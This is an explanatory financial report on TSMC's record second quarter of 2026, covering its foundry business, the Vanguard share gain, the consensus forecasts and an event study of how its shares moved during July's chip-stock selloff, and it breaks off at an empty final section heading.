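# Investor reaction to TSMC's record second quarter of 2026 and the doubts about AI spending

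## How AI spending reaches TSMC and its shareholders

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, reported record quarterly revenue and profit on 16 July 2026. It also raised its sales forecast for the year, but its share price then fell.

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. Apple, for example, designs the processor in an iPhone and TSMC makes it. TSMC started in 1987 in Hsinchu, Taiwan. It sells no chips under its own name and so, according to its 2025 annual report, never competes with its customers. Its major customers include Apple, Nvidia and AMD (Malay Mail, 2024). But the companies whose spending matters most to TSMC in 2026 are mostly customers of its customers.

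### From a data center to a chip factory

Cloud companies, which here include Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, order servers for their AI data centers from assemblers such as Taiwan's Hon Hai Precision. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips in these servers but has no factory to make them, so it orders wafers from TSMC. A wafer is a silicon disc, commonly 12 inches across, on which TSMC builds many copies of a chip at once.

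AI chips need a leading-edge process, meaning one of the newest generations of chip manufacturing. In 2026 these are 5, 3 and 2 nanometer (the numbers are names, not measurements of the chip). Chips from each new generation do more computing with the same electricity. TSMC expects chips made with A14, the generation due to follow 2 nanometer in 2028, to run 10% to 15% faster at the same power.

After finishing a wafer, TSMC cuts it into chips and packages them, a step that is unusually demanding for AI chips. Its CoWoS packaging joins several processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, made by other companies, so that data can move between them quickly. Packaging can delay the whole supply chain. In LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), a transcript of the July conference, TSMC's chairman and chief executive C.C. Wei said that packaging capacity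 was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth.

Part of Microsoft's spending then passes from TSMC to toolmakers, with whom TSMC arranges its machine purchases well in advance. Wei said that developing a technology, preparing the factories and bringing them to high-volume production takes more than five years, and five to seven years for A14. TSMC therefore commits money long before it knows how many chips customers will want.

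TSMC's sales depend on the budgets of cloud companies that may never send it an order. If Microsoft cuts its budget, Nvidia needs fewer wafers, but TSMC still has the factories. Chips run short when cloud companies raise their budgets faster than TSMC can build, as happened in 2026. TSMC therefore plans its capacity by talking to the cloud companies, which it calls its "customers' customers", as well as to the chip designers.

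TSMC also depends heavily on two customers, which it does not name in its annual report. They supplied 19% and 17% of its revenue in 2025. The larger one more than doubled its purchases, from NT$352 billion to NT$727 billion (New Taiwan dollars, about 32 to the US dollar), and that increase accounted for about 41% of TSMC's revenue growth that year. In its July results release, TSMC (2026) listed a possible drop in orders from a significant customer among the risks to its forecasts.

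### The financial terms

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product. According to TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026), the company had revenue of NT$1,270.38 billion from April to June and spent NT$410.07 billion making what it sold. That left NT$860.31 billion, a gross margin of 67.7%. The margin is sensitive to how busy the factories are, because a machine costs about the same whether it runs or stands idle.

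Capital spending, or capex, is what a company pays for factories and equipment. The company pays at once, but accountants deduct the cost from profit gradually over the years the equipment is in use, a charge called depreciation. If TSMC pays NT$100 million for a machine and spreads the cost over five years, the cash is gone on the first day, while profit is NT$20 million lower in each of the five years. In the second quarter, TSMC's capital spending was NT$496.00 billion, while its depreciation and amortization (the equivalent charge for assets such as licenses) came to only NT$198.54 billion, mostly for earlier purchases.

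Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus capital spending. In the second quarter, TSMC's free cash flow was NT$287.36 billion, from NT$783.36 billion in operating cash flow and NT$496.00 billion in capital spending. This was NT$60.85 billion less than in the first quarter, even though net profit rose by 23.4% to a record, because spending on factories grew faster than the cash coming in. An investor may reasonably care about either profit or free cash flow.

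Guidance is a company's published forecast of its own sales, margins or spending. In April 2026, for example, TSMC forecast second-quarter revenue of $39.0 billion to $40.2 billion, and actual revenue was $40.20 billion.

Consensus is the average of analysts' forecasts before a result comes out, and it depends on whose forecasts are included. In July TSMC gave guidance of $44.6 billion to $45.8 billion for third-quarter revenue. The British broker Hargreaves Lansdown compared this with an expected $42.8 billion. S&P Global (2026), which collects forecasts through its Visible Alpha service, reported that analysts had afterwards raised their average by 3.4% to $45.4 billion, which puts the earlier average at about $43.9 billion. The midpoint of TSMC's guidance was above both earlier figures, but the gap was nearly twice as large using Hargreaves Lansdown's figure.

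An earnings multiple is the share price divided by yearly earnings per share. On 3 June 2026, a TSMC share cost NT$2,425 (Focus Taiwan, 2026). TSMC had earned NT$66.25 per share in 2025, so buyers were paying about 37 times a year's earnings. A year earlier, the price was NT$950 and the latest yearly earnings were about NT$45, a multiple of 21. Earnings had risen 46% and the price more than 150%. The rest of the price gain came from the higher multiple, as investors paid for profits that TSMC had yet to make.

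Some of those profits came in the first half of 2026, when TSMC earned NT$49.33 per share. If it earned the same in the second half, the June share price would be about 25 times earnings rather than 37. Analysts can choose which year's earnings to use, and they often use a forecast for the year ahead. Whichever they use, the share price can fall while profits rise if investors come to expect less growth later and will no longer pay as high a multiple of earnings.

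### Why investors treat TSMC as a gauge of AI demand

Nvidia's sales are an imperfect measure of total AI spending because cloud companies can also buy chips from AMD or design their own. TSMC makes most of these alternatives too. Wei told analysts in July that the graphics processors, central processors and custom chips in AI data centers were all made at TSMC, with the same kind of leading-edge technology. Quartz (2026), citing an estimate from the research firm Counterpoint, put TSMC's share of the market for pure foundries at 73% in early 2026. TSMC's total sales should therefore change with cloud companies' overall spending, but may barely change when one chip designer takes business from another.

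To gauge how much AI spending reaches TSMC, investors look most closely at its sales in high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips. These sales made up 66% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up from 60% a year earlier. They grew about 50%, from roughly NT$560 billion to NT$840 billion, while all of TSMC's other sales, including smartphone and car chips, grew about 16%.

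The category also includes chips for personal computers, tablets, game consoles and mobile network base stations, and TSMC's quarterly table has no separate line for AI. The growth is still probably mostly AI, because TSMC expected PC shipments to decline in 2026 and server shipments to grow. TSMC books a sale when it delivers the chips, which can be some time before anyone uses them, particularly if the building or its power supply is late. Strong sales at TSMC are therefore evidence of what customers have ordered, but only indirect evidence of how much AI people are using.

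### Two markets for one share

TSMC's shares have traded in Taipei since 1994 and in New York, as American depositary receipts (ADRs), since 1997. A bank holds the Taiwanese shares and issues receipts for them in dollars, with each ADR representing five shares. TSMC's second-quarter earnings of NT$27.25 per share are therefore NT$136.25 per ADR, or $4.31 at the quarter's average exchange rate. According to TSMC, ADRs represented 20.49% of its shares in December 2025.

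The Taipei and New York markets are never open at the same time, which matters when matching a price move to news. Taipei trades from 9:00 to 13:30, and TSMC began its July conference at 14:00 Taiwan time, which was 2:00 in the morning in New York. Investors in New York could respond when their market opened later that day, while those in Taipei had to wait until the next morning, after they could see how New York had reacted.

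Taipei also limits an ordinary share's daily rise or fall to 10% of its reference price at the opening, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *Trading Mechanism Introduction*. A share with a reference price of NT$2,425 must stay between about NT$2,180 and NT$2,670 that day. A share that hits the lower limit can fall again the next day, so the price may take several days to fully reflect bad enough news. New York has no daily cap of this kind, so an ADR can fall by more than 10% in a session.

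TSMC makes up more than 40% of the Taiex, the main index of the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which weights companies by market value. A plunge in Taiwanese stocks may therefore be mainly a fall in TSMC. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares extend losses but TSMC bounces back* (2026) reports that, with the index a little above 42,000 points, a 1.31% rise in TSMC added about 240 points. Each 1% move in TSMC was therefore worth around 180 points, or 0.4% of the index. If TSMC fell by the full 10% daily limit and every other share in Taipei stayed flat, the Taiex would lose more than 4%.

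### Monthly sales and quarterly reports

TSMC publishes its sales every month, usually around the 10th of the following month. The June 2026 figure came out on 13 July, after a typhoon had closed offices on the planned day. The monthly release gives revenue in New Taiwan dollars, with comparisons to the month before and the year before, but doesn't cover profit, margins or the outlook. TSMC notes that the figures are unaudited.

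TSMC's revenue growth over a whole quarter is more useful than its growth in a single month, which can mislead. On 13 July TSMC reported June revenue of NT$442.68 billion, 67.9% more than a year earlier. In *TSMC's June sales drive revenue surge of 68% ahead of earnings report*, a Euronews article, Mealha (2026) took the numbers as a sign of continued strong demand for AI chips. Demand was strong, but June revenue was only 6.2% above May's. Much of the 67.9% came from the comparison with a weak June 2025, when revenue was about NT$264 billion, down from some NT$320 billion the month before. Year-on-year growth was 17.5% in April 2026 and 36.0% over the whole quarter.

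The quarterly report adds profit, gross margin, cash flow, capital spending, sales by type of chip and guidance for the next quarter, which together are most of what an investor needs to value the company. Executives also take questions from analysts at a conference. Listed companies in Taiwan have 45 days to file quarterly results, according to the Taiwan Stock Exchange's *The Taiwan Monthly*, and TSMC reported its second quarter 16 days after the quarter ended. It had no contact with investors or analysts during a quiet period covering the ten days before the conference.

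Investors could work out TSMC's record revenue on 13 July, three days before the company announced it. The monthly figures for April, May and June in TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026) add up to NT$1,270.38 billion, exactly the total in the quarterly report. They had to wait until 16 July to learn how much of that revenue TSMC had kept as profit, what it expected to sell next, and how much it planned to spend on factories.

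## What TSMC reported in July and what had been expected

Reports that investors were worried about AI spending appeared on 13 and 14 July, after TSMC published its June sales but before it published its full results, so they can't describe a reaction to the full results. The two announcements are easy to confuse because both included the same record revenue.

### The sales figure of 13 July

In TechSpot's *TSMC posts blowout $39 billion quarter, raising the same old AI question* (2026), Skye Jacobs wrote that investors had begun to question whether technology companies were building more capacity than they would need. She attributed their doubts to the use of debt for a significant part of the spending and to uncertainty about when or whether the investments would earn strong returns. She did not name any investors or cite a survey or share price. Her article links to a Bloomberg story from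 the same day, but in a sentence about TSMC's central role in AI, not in the passage about investors. She also included C.C. Wei's contrasting warning in June that TSMC would be unable to keep up with American demand for years.

The Italian games site Multiplayer.it ran a similar story the next day, Raffaele Staccini's *TSMC cresce del 36%* ("TSMC grows 36%"). The headline added that demand for AI chips was frightening the markets, but the article attributed the doubts to "some investors". Staccini and Jacobs both put AI infrastructure spending in 2026 at $725 billion, which Staccini credited to industry estimates, and both articles carried a graphic from App Economy Insights. The two stories may well have a common source, so they are weak evidence of widespread worry. The graphic in Staccini's article includes TSMC's net profit, which the company had not yet published for the second quarter,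 so it presumably shows an earlier period.

Both writers also emphasized June's 68% growth. Jacobs thought it suggested that AI orders were accelerating, and Staccini took it as confirmation of an unprecedented acceleration in data-center construction. The quarter's 36% growth is a safer guide because June 2025 was weak. According to Mealha, the 20 analysts surveyed by LSEG had forecast quarterly revenue of NT$1.264 trillion, and TSMC reported NT$1.270 trillion. The difference was only 0.5%, so Jacobs was right to call the result in line with expectations.

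### Why some headlines had $39 billion

TechSpot's $39 billion and TSMC's $40.20 billion both refer to sales of NT$1,270.38 billion, converted at different exchange rates. TSMC used the quarter's average of 31.60 New Taiwan dollars to the US dollar. On 13 July, journalists had to convert TSMC's monthly figures themselves. Wealth Professional's *Chipmaker's revenue jumps 67.9% on surging AI demand* gives $39.62 billion, a calculation it credits to Reuters, which implies a rate of about 32.1. The amounts in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's June sales smash previous monthly record* (2026), published the same day, imply the same rate. TechSpot's article gave $39.6 billion, but its headline dropped the decimal.

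TSMC's exchange rate is better for judging the quarter because it reflects the months when the company made the sales. The choice matters because the gap between $39.6 billion and $40.2 billion is 1.5%, three times the margin by which revenue beat LSEG's consensus.

Wealth Professional and Quartz both reported the lower figure, about $39.6 billion, and wrongly said it beat TSMC's guidance of $39.0 billion to $40.2 billion, although it is the middle of that range. At TSMC's own exchange rate, revenue was right at the top of the range. TrendForce's *TSMC's June Revenue Hits Record NT$442.7 Billion* (2026) avoided the problem by converting the guidance into New Taiwan dollars, roughly NT$1.24 trillion to NT$1.27 trillion, and correctly placed sales at the upper end.

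Revenue rose 36.0% in New Taiwan dollars but 33.7% in US dollars, because the US dollar was weaker a year earlier, averaging 31.05 New Taiwan dollars. TSMC forecasts its yearly growth in US dollars, so 33.7% is the number to compare with that forecast.

### The results of 16 July

There was no single consensus forecast for the full results. Hargreaves Lansdown's *TSMC (Q2 Results)* uses LSEG's average forecasts in US dollars, while Financial News' *TSMC Reports Earnings, Sets New Record for Net Profit* (2026) gives LSEG's forecasts in New Taiwan dollars. Webull's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q2 Preview* gives a revenue forecast from another data service, Benzinga Pro. Qasim and Tyagi's *TSMC postQ* (2026) compares the results with forecasts from S&P Global's Visible Alpha.

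| | TSMC in July | TSMC's April guidance | Consensus before the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter revenue, US dollars | $40.20 billion | $39.0–40.2 billion | Hargreaves Lansdown: $39.0 billion; Webull: $39.76 billion |
| Second-quarter revenue, New Taiwan dollars | NT$1,270.38 billion | About NT$1,236–1,274 billion | Financial News: NT$1,264 billion |
| Gross margin | 67.7% | 65.5–67.5% | Qasim and Tyagi: below the actual figure |
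| Operating margin | 60.3% | 56.5–58.5% | About 56.7%, from Hargreaves Lansdown's figures |
| Net income | NT$706.56 billion (up 77.4%) | None | Financial News: NT$632.64 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue | $44.6–45.8 billion | None | Hargreaves Lansdown: $42.8 billion; Qasim and Tyagi: about $43.9 billion |
| Revenue growth in 2026, US dollars | Slightly above 40% | Above 30% | About 35%, from Qasim and Tyagi's figures |

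Operating margin, the share of revenue left after production, research, sales and administrative costs, was the clearest surprise in the quarter's results. It was 1.8 percentage points above the top of TSMC's forecast range, while gross margin was only 0.2 points above. Operating expenses had fallen to 7.8% of revenue, from 8.3% in the first quarter. Other operating income of NT$5.27 billion, which had risen mainly because of insurance claims for an April 2024 earthquake, also raised the margin slightly. Without it, the operating margin would still have been 59.9%.

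The improvement from the second quarter of 2025 was much larger. Revenue rose 36.0% while the cost of making the products rose only 6.1%, so gross margin increased from 58.6% to 67.7% and operating income grew 65.4%. TSMC attributed the gain since the first quarter mainly to cost improvements and busier factories, which its overseas factories partly offset.

### How much of the profit came from Vanguard shares

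Net income grew faster than operating income because of a sale unrelated to AI demand. In May TSMC sold 152 million shares of Vanguard International Semiconductor, a smaller Taiwanese chipmaker, for about NT$24.4 billion. It recorded a gain of NT$63.20 billion, more than twice what it received.

The rest of the gain came from a change in accounting. TSMC had owned about 27% of Vanguard, enough for accountants to assume it had significant influence over the company. It therefore valued the stake at its original cost, adjusted for Vanguard's later profits and dividends, rather than at market price. At the end of 2025, the stake was worth NT$18.2 billion on TSMC's books and NT$46.7 billion on the market. The sale reduced TSMC's holding to 19%. According to TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the company then lost its significant influence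 and revalued its remaining shares at NT$56.4 billion. If the old book value is spread evenly over all the shares, about NT$44 billion of the gain, or 70%, was on shares TSMC still owned.

The gain is unlikely to recur. TSMC now records changes in the value of its remaining Vanguard shares outside net income, and when it announced the sale (TSMC, 2026), it had no plan to sell more in the foreseeable future.

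TSMC said in a passage it added to LSEG's transcript after the July call that the gain added NT$2.24 per share. Without it, earnings were NT$25.01 per share instead of NT$27.25. Qasim and Tyagi calculated that reported earnings per share beat the Visible Alpha consensus by 12.6%, which implies a forecast of about NT$24.20. Without the gain, earnings beat that forecast by only 3.3%. Excluding the gain also reduces the beat against LSEG's net income forecast from 11.7% to about 2.5%.

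This comparison is fair only if the analysts left the gain out of their forecasts. They had time to include it, because the final number was public almost two months before the results. Washinmura's *2330 TSMC* (2026), a summary of TSMC's stock exchange filing of 15 May, gives an estimated gain of about NT$71.8 billion. TSMC then sold the shares at NT$160.6 each, 9% below that day's closing price, and cut the estimate to NT$63.2 billion on 18 May, according to Washinmura's *TSMC Disposes of 152 Million VIS Shares, Recording NT$63.2 Billion Gain* (2026).

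Most analysts probably still left the gain out of their forecasts. If LSEG's forecast of NT$632.64 billion included the whole gain, about NT$58 billion after tax, it implied an operating margin of about 53%, assuming the quarter's actual tax rate and the first quarter's level of other non-operating income. That is more than three points below the bottom of TSMC's own guidance, and TSMC had just reported 58.1% for the first quarter. If the forecast left the gain out, it implied a margin of about 59%, which is much more plausible.

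Hargreaves Lansdown's figures suggest that the underlying beat was larger than 3%. Operating profit, which excludes the Vanguard gain, was $24.3 billion against an expected $22.1 billion, a beat of 10%. However, the revenue forecast in those figures, $39.0 billion, looks too low. It is at the bottom of TSMC's guidance, while LSEG's forecast of NT$1.264 trillion equals $40.0 billion at the quarter's average exchange rate. Applying Hargreaves Lansdown's expected margin to that higher revenue reduces the operating beat to about 7%. Some analysts may have included the Vanguard gain in their forecasts, in which case 3% is too low. A range of 3% to 7% seems reasonable for the ordinary business, well below the 12.6% in the published comparison.

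The 77.4% growth in net income needs a similar correction. The second quarter of 2025 had no gain like the one on Vanguard, but it had smaller unusual items. TSMC made NT$11.1 billion on financial instruments that quarter, compared with NT$1.6 billion a year later, and lost NT$4.8 billion on exchange rates. Adjustments to earlier years' taxes also raised profit in both quarters, by NT$14.2 billion in 2025 and NT$10.6 billion in 2026. Net income grew about 63% without the Vanguard gain, and about 66% without either the gain or the tax adjustments, which is almost the same as the growth in operating income.

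### More wafers, at lower prices than expected

Qasim and Tyagi also found that revenue was 4.2% above consensus for 3-nanometer wafers and 6% above for 5-nanometer wafers, but about 51% below for 2-nanometer wafers. TSMC reported NT$31.9 billion in 2-nanometer wafer sales, about NT$33 billion less than analysts had expected. The extra sales of 3- and 5-nanometer wafers together roughly equaled that shortfall, so total revenue from the three generations was close to forecast.

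The shortfall at 2 nanometer looks more like a delay than weak demand. TSMC first reported revenue from the process in the second quarter, and said its inventory had grown from 80 to 87 days mainly because it was preparing to raise 2-nanometer output. Unfinished products accounted for most of the increase in inventory during the first half of the year, rising from NT$188 billion to NT$284 billion. The delay may have helped the second-quarter gross margin, since TSMC expects 2-nanometer production to lower its margin at first.

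TSMC shipped the equivalent of 4.34 million 12-inch wafers, 4.8% more than analysts had forecast. The consensus implied about 4.14 million, slightly fewer than in the first quarter. Factories ran at 96.6% of capacity, around four percentage points above consensus. Qasim and Tyagi concluded that higher volume was the main driver of the earnings beat. That is probably right for the ordinary business, but it can't be right for the full 12.6% beat, because most of that came from the Vanguard gain.

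Average wafer prices were below forecast. The shortfall in 2-nanometer wafers is a more likely cause than analysts overestimating TSMC's power to raise prices. Those wafers are the most expensive that TSMC sells, so having fewer of them lowers the average even if no customer gets a discount. Wafer revenue divided by shipments was about NT$248,000 per wafer, up 7% from the first quarter and 16% from a year earlier. Growth in wafer revenue over the year came about equally from selling more wafers and from higher revenue per wafer. The increase in revenue per wafer partly reflects a shift toward newer processes, so it doesn't show how much TSMC raised the price of any particular wafer.

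With factories already 96.6% full, TSMC had little room left to increase output without adding equipment or getting more from what it had.

### The new sales forecasts

TSMC's forecasts were a bigger surprise than its second-quarter revenue. The midpoint of its third-quarter revenue forecast was $45.2 billion, 3% to 6% above consensus. That would be 12% more than in the second quarter and 37% more than in the same quarter of 2025. At TSMC's assumed exchange rate of 32 New Taiwan dollars to the US dollar, revenue in New Taiwan dollars would grow about 14% from the second quarter.

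TSMC also forecast a gross margin of 65% to 67%, slightly lower than it had just achieved, and raised its budget for factories. Qasim and Tyagi found the margin forecast in line with analysts' expectations, while Hargreaves Lansdown called it slightly low.

TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth by about ten percentage points, to slightly above 40%. Analysts had already expected about half of that increase. Before the results, the Visible Alpha consensus for 2026 revenue was about $165 billion, 35% more than TSMC's 2025 revenue of roughly $122 billion. The new forecast implies at least $171 billion. TSMC had sold $76.1 billion in the first half, so if it reached the midpoint of its third-quarter guidance, it would still need about $50 billion in the fourth quarter, 11% more than in the third.

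## How the shares moved in July and how much was due to TSMC

TSMC's shares closed in Taipei at NT$2,470 on 16 July, half an hour before the company's conference began, and at NT$2,425 on 31 July. They lost 1.8% between those dates, while the rest of the Taipei market lost about 8%. In that time they fell 7.29% in a single day, sank to NT$2,200 and then rose by the 10% daily limit. Chip stocks around the world moved similarly, and most of TSMC's fall on 16 and 17 July was part of a wider decline in those stocks.

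### Closing prices from 13 to 31 July

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, fell 21% in July. It was the index's worst month since October 2008, according to *Wall Street’s favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market* (Vlastelica, 2026). TSMC's US-listed shares (ADRs) fell 15%.

The Taipei prices below come from Focus Taiwan's daily market reports, and some are calculated from the next day's change. Percentages are changes from the previous close, and a dash means there is no confirmed closing figure.

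| Date | TSMC in Taipei | Taiex | TSMC's ADR | Philadelphia index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July | — | 45,380.52 (+0.06%) | — | — |
| 14 July | — | 44,737.95 (−1.42%) | — | — |
| 15 July | NT$2,440 | 45,631 (+2.0%) | — | — |
| 16 July | NT$2,470 (+1.23%), before the results | 45,624.98 (−0.01%) | −2.3% or −4% | −4.29% |
| 17 July | NT$2,290 (−7.29%) | 42,671.27 (−6.47%) | More than 3% down in the afternoon | −1.6% |
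| 20 July | NT$2,320 (+1.31%) | 42,449.70 (−0.52%) | — | +0.60% |
| 21 July | NT$2,410 (+3.88%) | 44,232.87 (+4.20%) | +5.5% | +5.2% |
| 23 July | NT$2,405 | 44,850.81 | — | Fell |
| 24 July | NT$2,350 (−2.29%) | 43,654.84 (−2.67%) | — | Fell |
| 27 July | NT$2,350 (unchanged) | 43,634.19 (−0.05%) | — | Fell |
| 28 July | NT$2,280 (−2.98%) | 41,603.36 (−4.65%) | — | −4.49% |
| 29 July | NT$2,200 (−3.51%) | 40,039.18 (−3.76%) | More than 3% down in the morning | More than 4% down in the morning |
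| 30 July | NT$2,205 (+0.23%) | 39,933.30 (−0.26%) | +7.64% | +8.19% |
| 31 July | NT$2,425 (+9.98%) | 43,119.75 (+7.98%) | — | About +0.1% |

Some published figures are wrong. TechNews' *費半血洗 4.2%！台積利多失靈、夜盤驟跌，4 萬 5 大關面臨生死決戰* (2026) gives 45,631 as the Taiex's close on 16 July, up 2%. That figure is 2% above the close on 14 July, so it was the close on 15 July. Chotimah's *TAIEX Closes at Over-2-Month Low on Tech Weakness* (2026) puts TSMC's fall on 29 July at 2.2%. But Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares end below 40,000 after wild 1,700-point swing* reports that TSMC rose NT$5 to NT$2,205 the next day, so it must have closed at NT$2,200 on 29 July, down 3.5%.

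Sources disagree on how far the ADR fell on 16 July. TNW's *TSMC posted record $40 billion revenue. Its stock fell 4%* gives 4%, while *台積電交出滿分法說,半導體為什麼反而大跌?* (2026), a post on the Taiwanese investment blog learninvestnote, gives about 2.3%. The blog is less established than TNW, but its figure is probably the close. The blog labels it as a closing figure, and its falls for the chip index (4.3%) and the Nasdaq (1.47%) match those in CBA Newsroom's *Wall Street falls as chip weakness offsets solid earnings* (2026). TNW gives neither a price nor a time of day. The calculations below use both figures.

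### New York reacted first

TSMC's shares rose 1.23% in Taipei on 16 July, before the results came out, so the rise can't have been a reaction to them. Focus Taiwan's *Taiex ends little changed as TSMC's rebound erases earlier losses* (2026) attributed the rise to continued enthusiasm for AI. Investors in New York traded on the results first, and the chip index had fallen 4.29% by the time Taipei reopened on 17 July.

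Taipei therefore fell on 17 July in response to both TSMC's results and New York's losses. Adding that drop to the ADR's fall the day before would count much of the same news twice.

The Taiex lost 2,953.71 points that day, the most in its history. *Taiex suffers biggest single-day point drop in history* (Chang, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) linked the fall in shares to TSMC's forecast of lower profit margins. TSMC had forecast an operating margin of 56% to 58% for the third quarter, down from 60.3%. The lower gross margin, at least, did not surprise analysts much.

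The timing of the fall within the day also suggests that TSMC's results don't fully explain it. The Taiex opened at 45,234, only 391 points lower, and lost the other 2,563 points during the session. Investors were probably already more worried than the opening value suggests, since TechNews reported that futures on the index had dropped more than 1,200 points overnight. Even counting that drop, more than half of the fall seems to have come after the market opened, when investors had already had a night to study the results.

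Foreign institutions sold a record net NT$189.04 billion of shares, most of the net NT$261.71 billion sold by Taiwan's three main groups of institutional investors.

### Measuring TSMC's own part in the fall

An event study estimates how much of a price move came from a particular piece of news. The simplest kind subtracts the sector's return from the share's return on the day:

company-specific return = share's return − sector's return

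If a share falls 5% while its sector falls 4%, the company-specific return is −1 percentage point.

The chip index fell 4.29% on 16 July, the first day investors could respond to TSMC's results. TSMC's company-specific return that day was +0.3 percentage points if its ADR fell 4%, or +2.0 points if it fell 2.3%. Either way, TSMC did no worse than chip stocks in general.

The calculation for Taipei takes an extra step because TSMC is such a large part of the Taiex that comparing it with the whole index would partly compare it with itself. Focus Taiwan reported TSMC's contribution to the index on several days, and it was consistently about 8 points for each NT$1 change in the share price. On 28 July, for example, a fall of NT$70 took about 560 points off the Taiex, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiex suffers third steepest point drop amid AI spending concerns*.

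TSMC's NT$180 fall on 17 July took about 1,440 points off the index, and all the other companies together took off about 1,514. Those companies had made up roughly 25,865 points of the index the day before, so together they fell 5.9%. TSMC's company-specific return was −1.4 percentage points, or about NT$36 of the NT$180 fall.

The same method gives these results for other days:

| Period | TSMC | Rest of the Taiex | Company-specific return |
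|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | −7.3% | −5.9% | −1.4 points |
| 20 July | +1.3% | −1.9% | +3.2 points |
| 21 July | +3.9% | +4.5% | −0.6 points |
| 24 July | −2.3% | −3.0% | +0.7 points |
| 28 July | −3.0% | −5.9% | +2.9 points |
| 31 July | +10.0% | +6.4% | +3.6 points |
| From 16 July's close to 31 July's | −1.8% | −8.3% | +6.5 points |

TSMC's shares lost ground against others in Taipei on 17 July and recovered it on the next trading day. If investors had decided that the results made TSMC a worse company to own than the others, they reversed that judgement after the weekend.

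The rest of the Taiex includes banks, food companies and telecom operators, which tend to fall less than chip stocks when investors worry about AI. TSMC fell less than several other Taiwanese chip companies on 17 July. United Microelectronics, a smaller foundry, and the memory maker Nanya both fell by the 10% daily limit, and the chip designer MediaTek lost nearly 9%.

The simple method also assumes that TSMC normally moves as much as its sector. Over July, the ADR moved only about 0.7 times as much as the chip index. If that ratio were normal, the index's fall on 16 July should have lowered the ADR by about 3.1%, and nearly one percentage point of a 4% fall would be specific to TSMC. But one month is too short to establish a ratio, especially a month that includes the results, and on 21 and 30 July the ADR moved almost one for one with the index.

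Differences of about a percentage point are small in a month this volatile. Vlastelica reported that the chip index closed up or down by at least 4% on nearly half of July's trading days, so its fall on 16 July was almost ordinary. Xu (2026) found in *Hedging Demand Spikes Amid AI-Driven Market Rotation* that option prices on a large chip fund implied annual volatility of 59%, the highest in a year. That corresponds to a typical daily move of about 3.7%.

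### When TSMC's news moves the whole sector

An event study can miss TSMC's influence if news about the company moves every chip stock, as happened on 21 July. The chip index rose 5.2% in New York, which trend.at's *US-Börsen schließen fester, Chipaktien erholen sich kräftig* (2026) attributed to a media report that TSMC planned to raise its prices. TSMC's ADR rose 5.5% (徐, 2026, *AI股回神！半導體領軍反攻 美股費半飆逾5％、台積電ADR漲5.5％*), but its company-specific return was just 0.3 percentage points.

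The July results could have had the same kind of effect. Semafor's *Markets sink on global selloff in chip stocks* (2026) linked the fall of 16 July to TSMC's announcement that it would invest another $100 billion in American factories, and TNW blamed the higher capital spending forecast for 2026. If investors took TSMC's plans as a reason to worry about all chip companies, subtracting the sector's return would hide the effect of those plans on TSMC's own shares.

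Most of the July fall came before TSMC's results, which limits how much damage they could have done. TNW's *The AI chip trade cracked this week* (2026), published on 3 July, reported that chip stocks had lost 12% in two sessions. By the close on 17 July, the Philadelphia index was down 18.2% for the month, according to van Doorn's *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July* (2026). Excluding the falls of 16 and 17 July, the index was already down about 13% the evening before TSMC reported. Those two days account for only about 5 of the 21 percentage points that the index lost in July, so TSMC's results would explain about a quarter of the month's fall even if they had caused the whole fall on both days.

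TSMC's own shares had also started falling early. They lost 15% in July, which cut the company's market value by more than $380 billion, or about $73 per ADR. That implies an ADR price of roughly $490 at the start of the month. By 10 July the price was $434.11, about a tenth lower. On 13 July, when TSMC published its June sales, the ADR had fallen another 0.6% by late morning. Briefing.com's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing lower despite substantial revenue increase* (2026) describes this as part of a broader retreat from chip stocks.

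The results probably didn't cause all of the share moves on 16 July either. O'Hare (2026), in *Semiconductor stocks doing the rotational driving*, wrote that morning that American chip stocks were following South Korea's main index, the Kospi, which had fallen 6.4%. Seoul closes at 14:30 Taiwan time, so most of its session was over before TSMC's conference began. Morningstar's *Chip Selloff Deepens As Investors Rotate Away From Tech Stocks* dates a 6.4% fall in the Kospi to Friday, 17 July. If this is the same fall, it must have happened on Thursday, 16 July, because O'Hare had already reported it.

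The biggest losses on 16 July were also among makers of memory chips, while TSMC makes mainly processors. Kim (2026) reported that Sandisk fell 12.63% and the ADR of SK Hynix 13.69%. TSMC's customer Nvidia fell only 2.40%. A general worry about AI spending could have hurt all of these companies, but TSMC's factory budget is unlikely to explain why the memory makers fell several times as much as Nvidia.

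### Investors had large profits to protect

The chip index had doubled in the first half of 2026, so investors who sold in July could still have large gains. Some analysts told ABC News that this profit-taking was the main cause of the rout (*What to know about the AI chip stock selloff*, 2026). Sandisk, for example, rose 858% in the first half of the year, then lost almost half its value in July.

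Nvidia's share price supports this explanation. Van Doorn (2026) reported in *How your winning stock-index fund can turn on a dime* that Nvidia was the only one of 30 chip stocks still up for the month on 17 July, with a gain of 1.4%. If investors had mainly wanted to avoid companies that depend on AI spending, Nvidia should have been among the first stocks they sold. Nvidia had also risen only about 10% since the start of the year, so its shareholders had much less recent profit to take.

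CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centers, is an exception to this pattern. It was down 26.5% for July by the same date, though it had gained only about 39% in the first half, far less than the index. Doubts about whether data centers will pay off explain CoreWeave's fall better than profit-taking does.

Many investors also owned the same few stocks. Barclays analysts had warned before the results season that holdings of the AI leaders were unusually large, so prices might fall even on good news. When most people who like a company already own its shares, a strong report brings in few new buyers. Morningstar quoted Barclays as saying that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machinery, had both largely exceeded expectations, yet shares in both fell.

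Much of the money appears to have moved into other stocks. On 16 July the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell only 0.20%, and five of the S&P 500's sectors rose over the week. Neil Wilson, a strategist at the broker Saxo, said investors were moving out of technology and into energy, consumer staples and real estate. They could have made these trades to take profits or because they had lost faith in AI.

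### Borrowed money and forced selling

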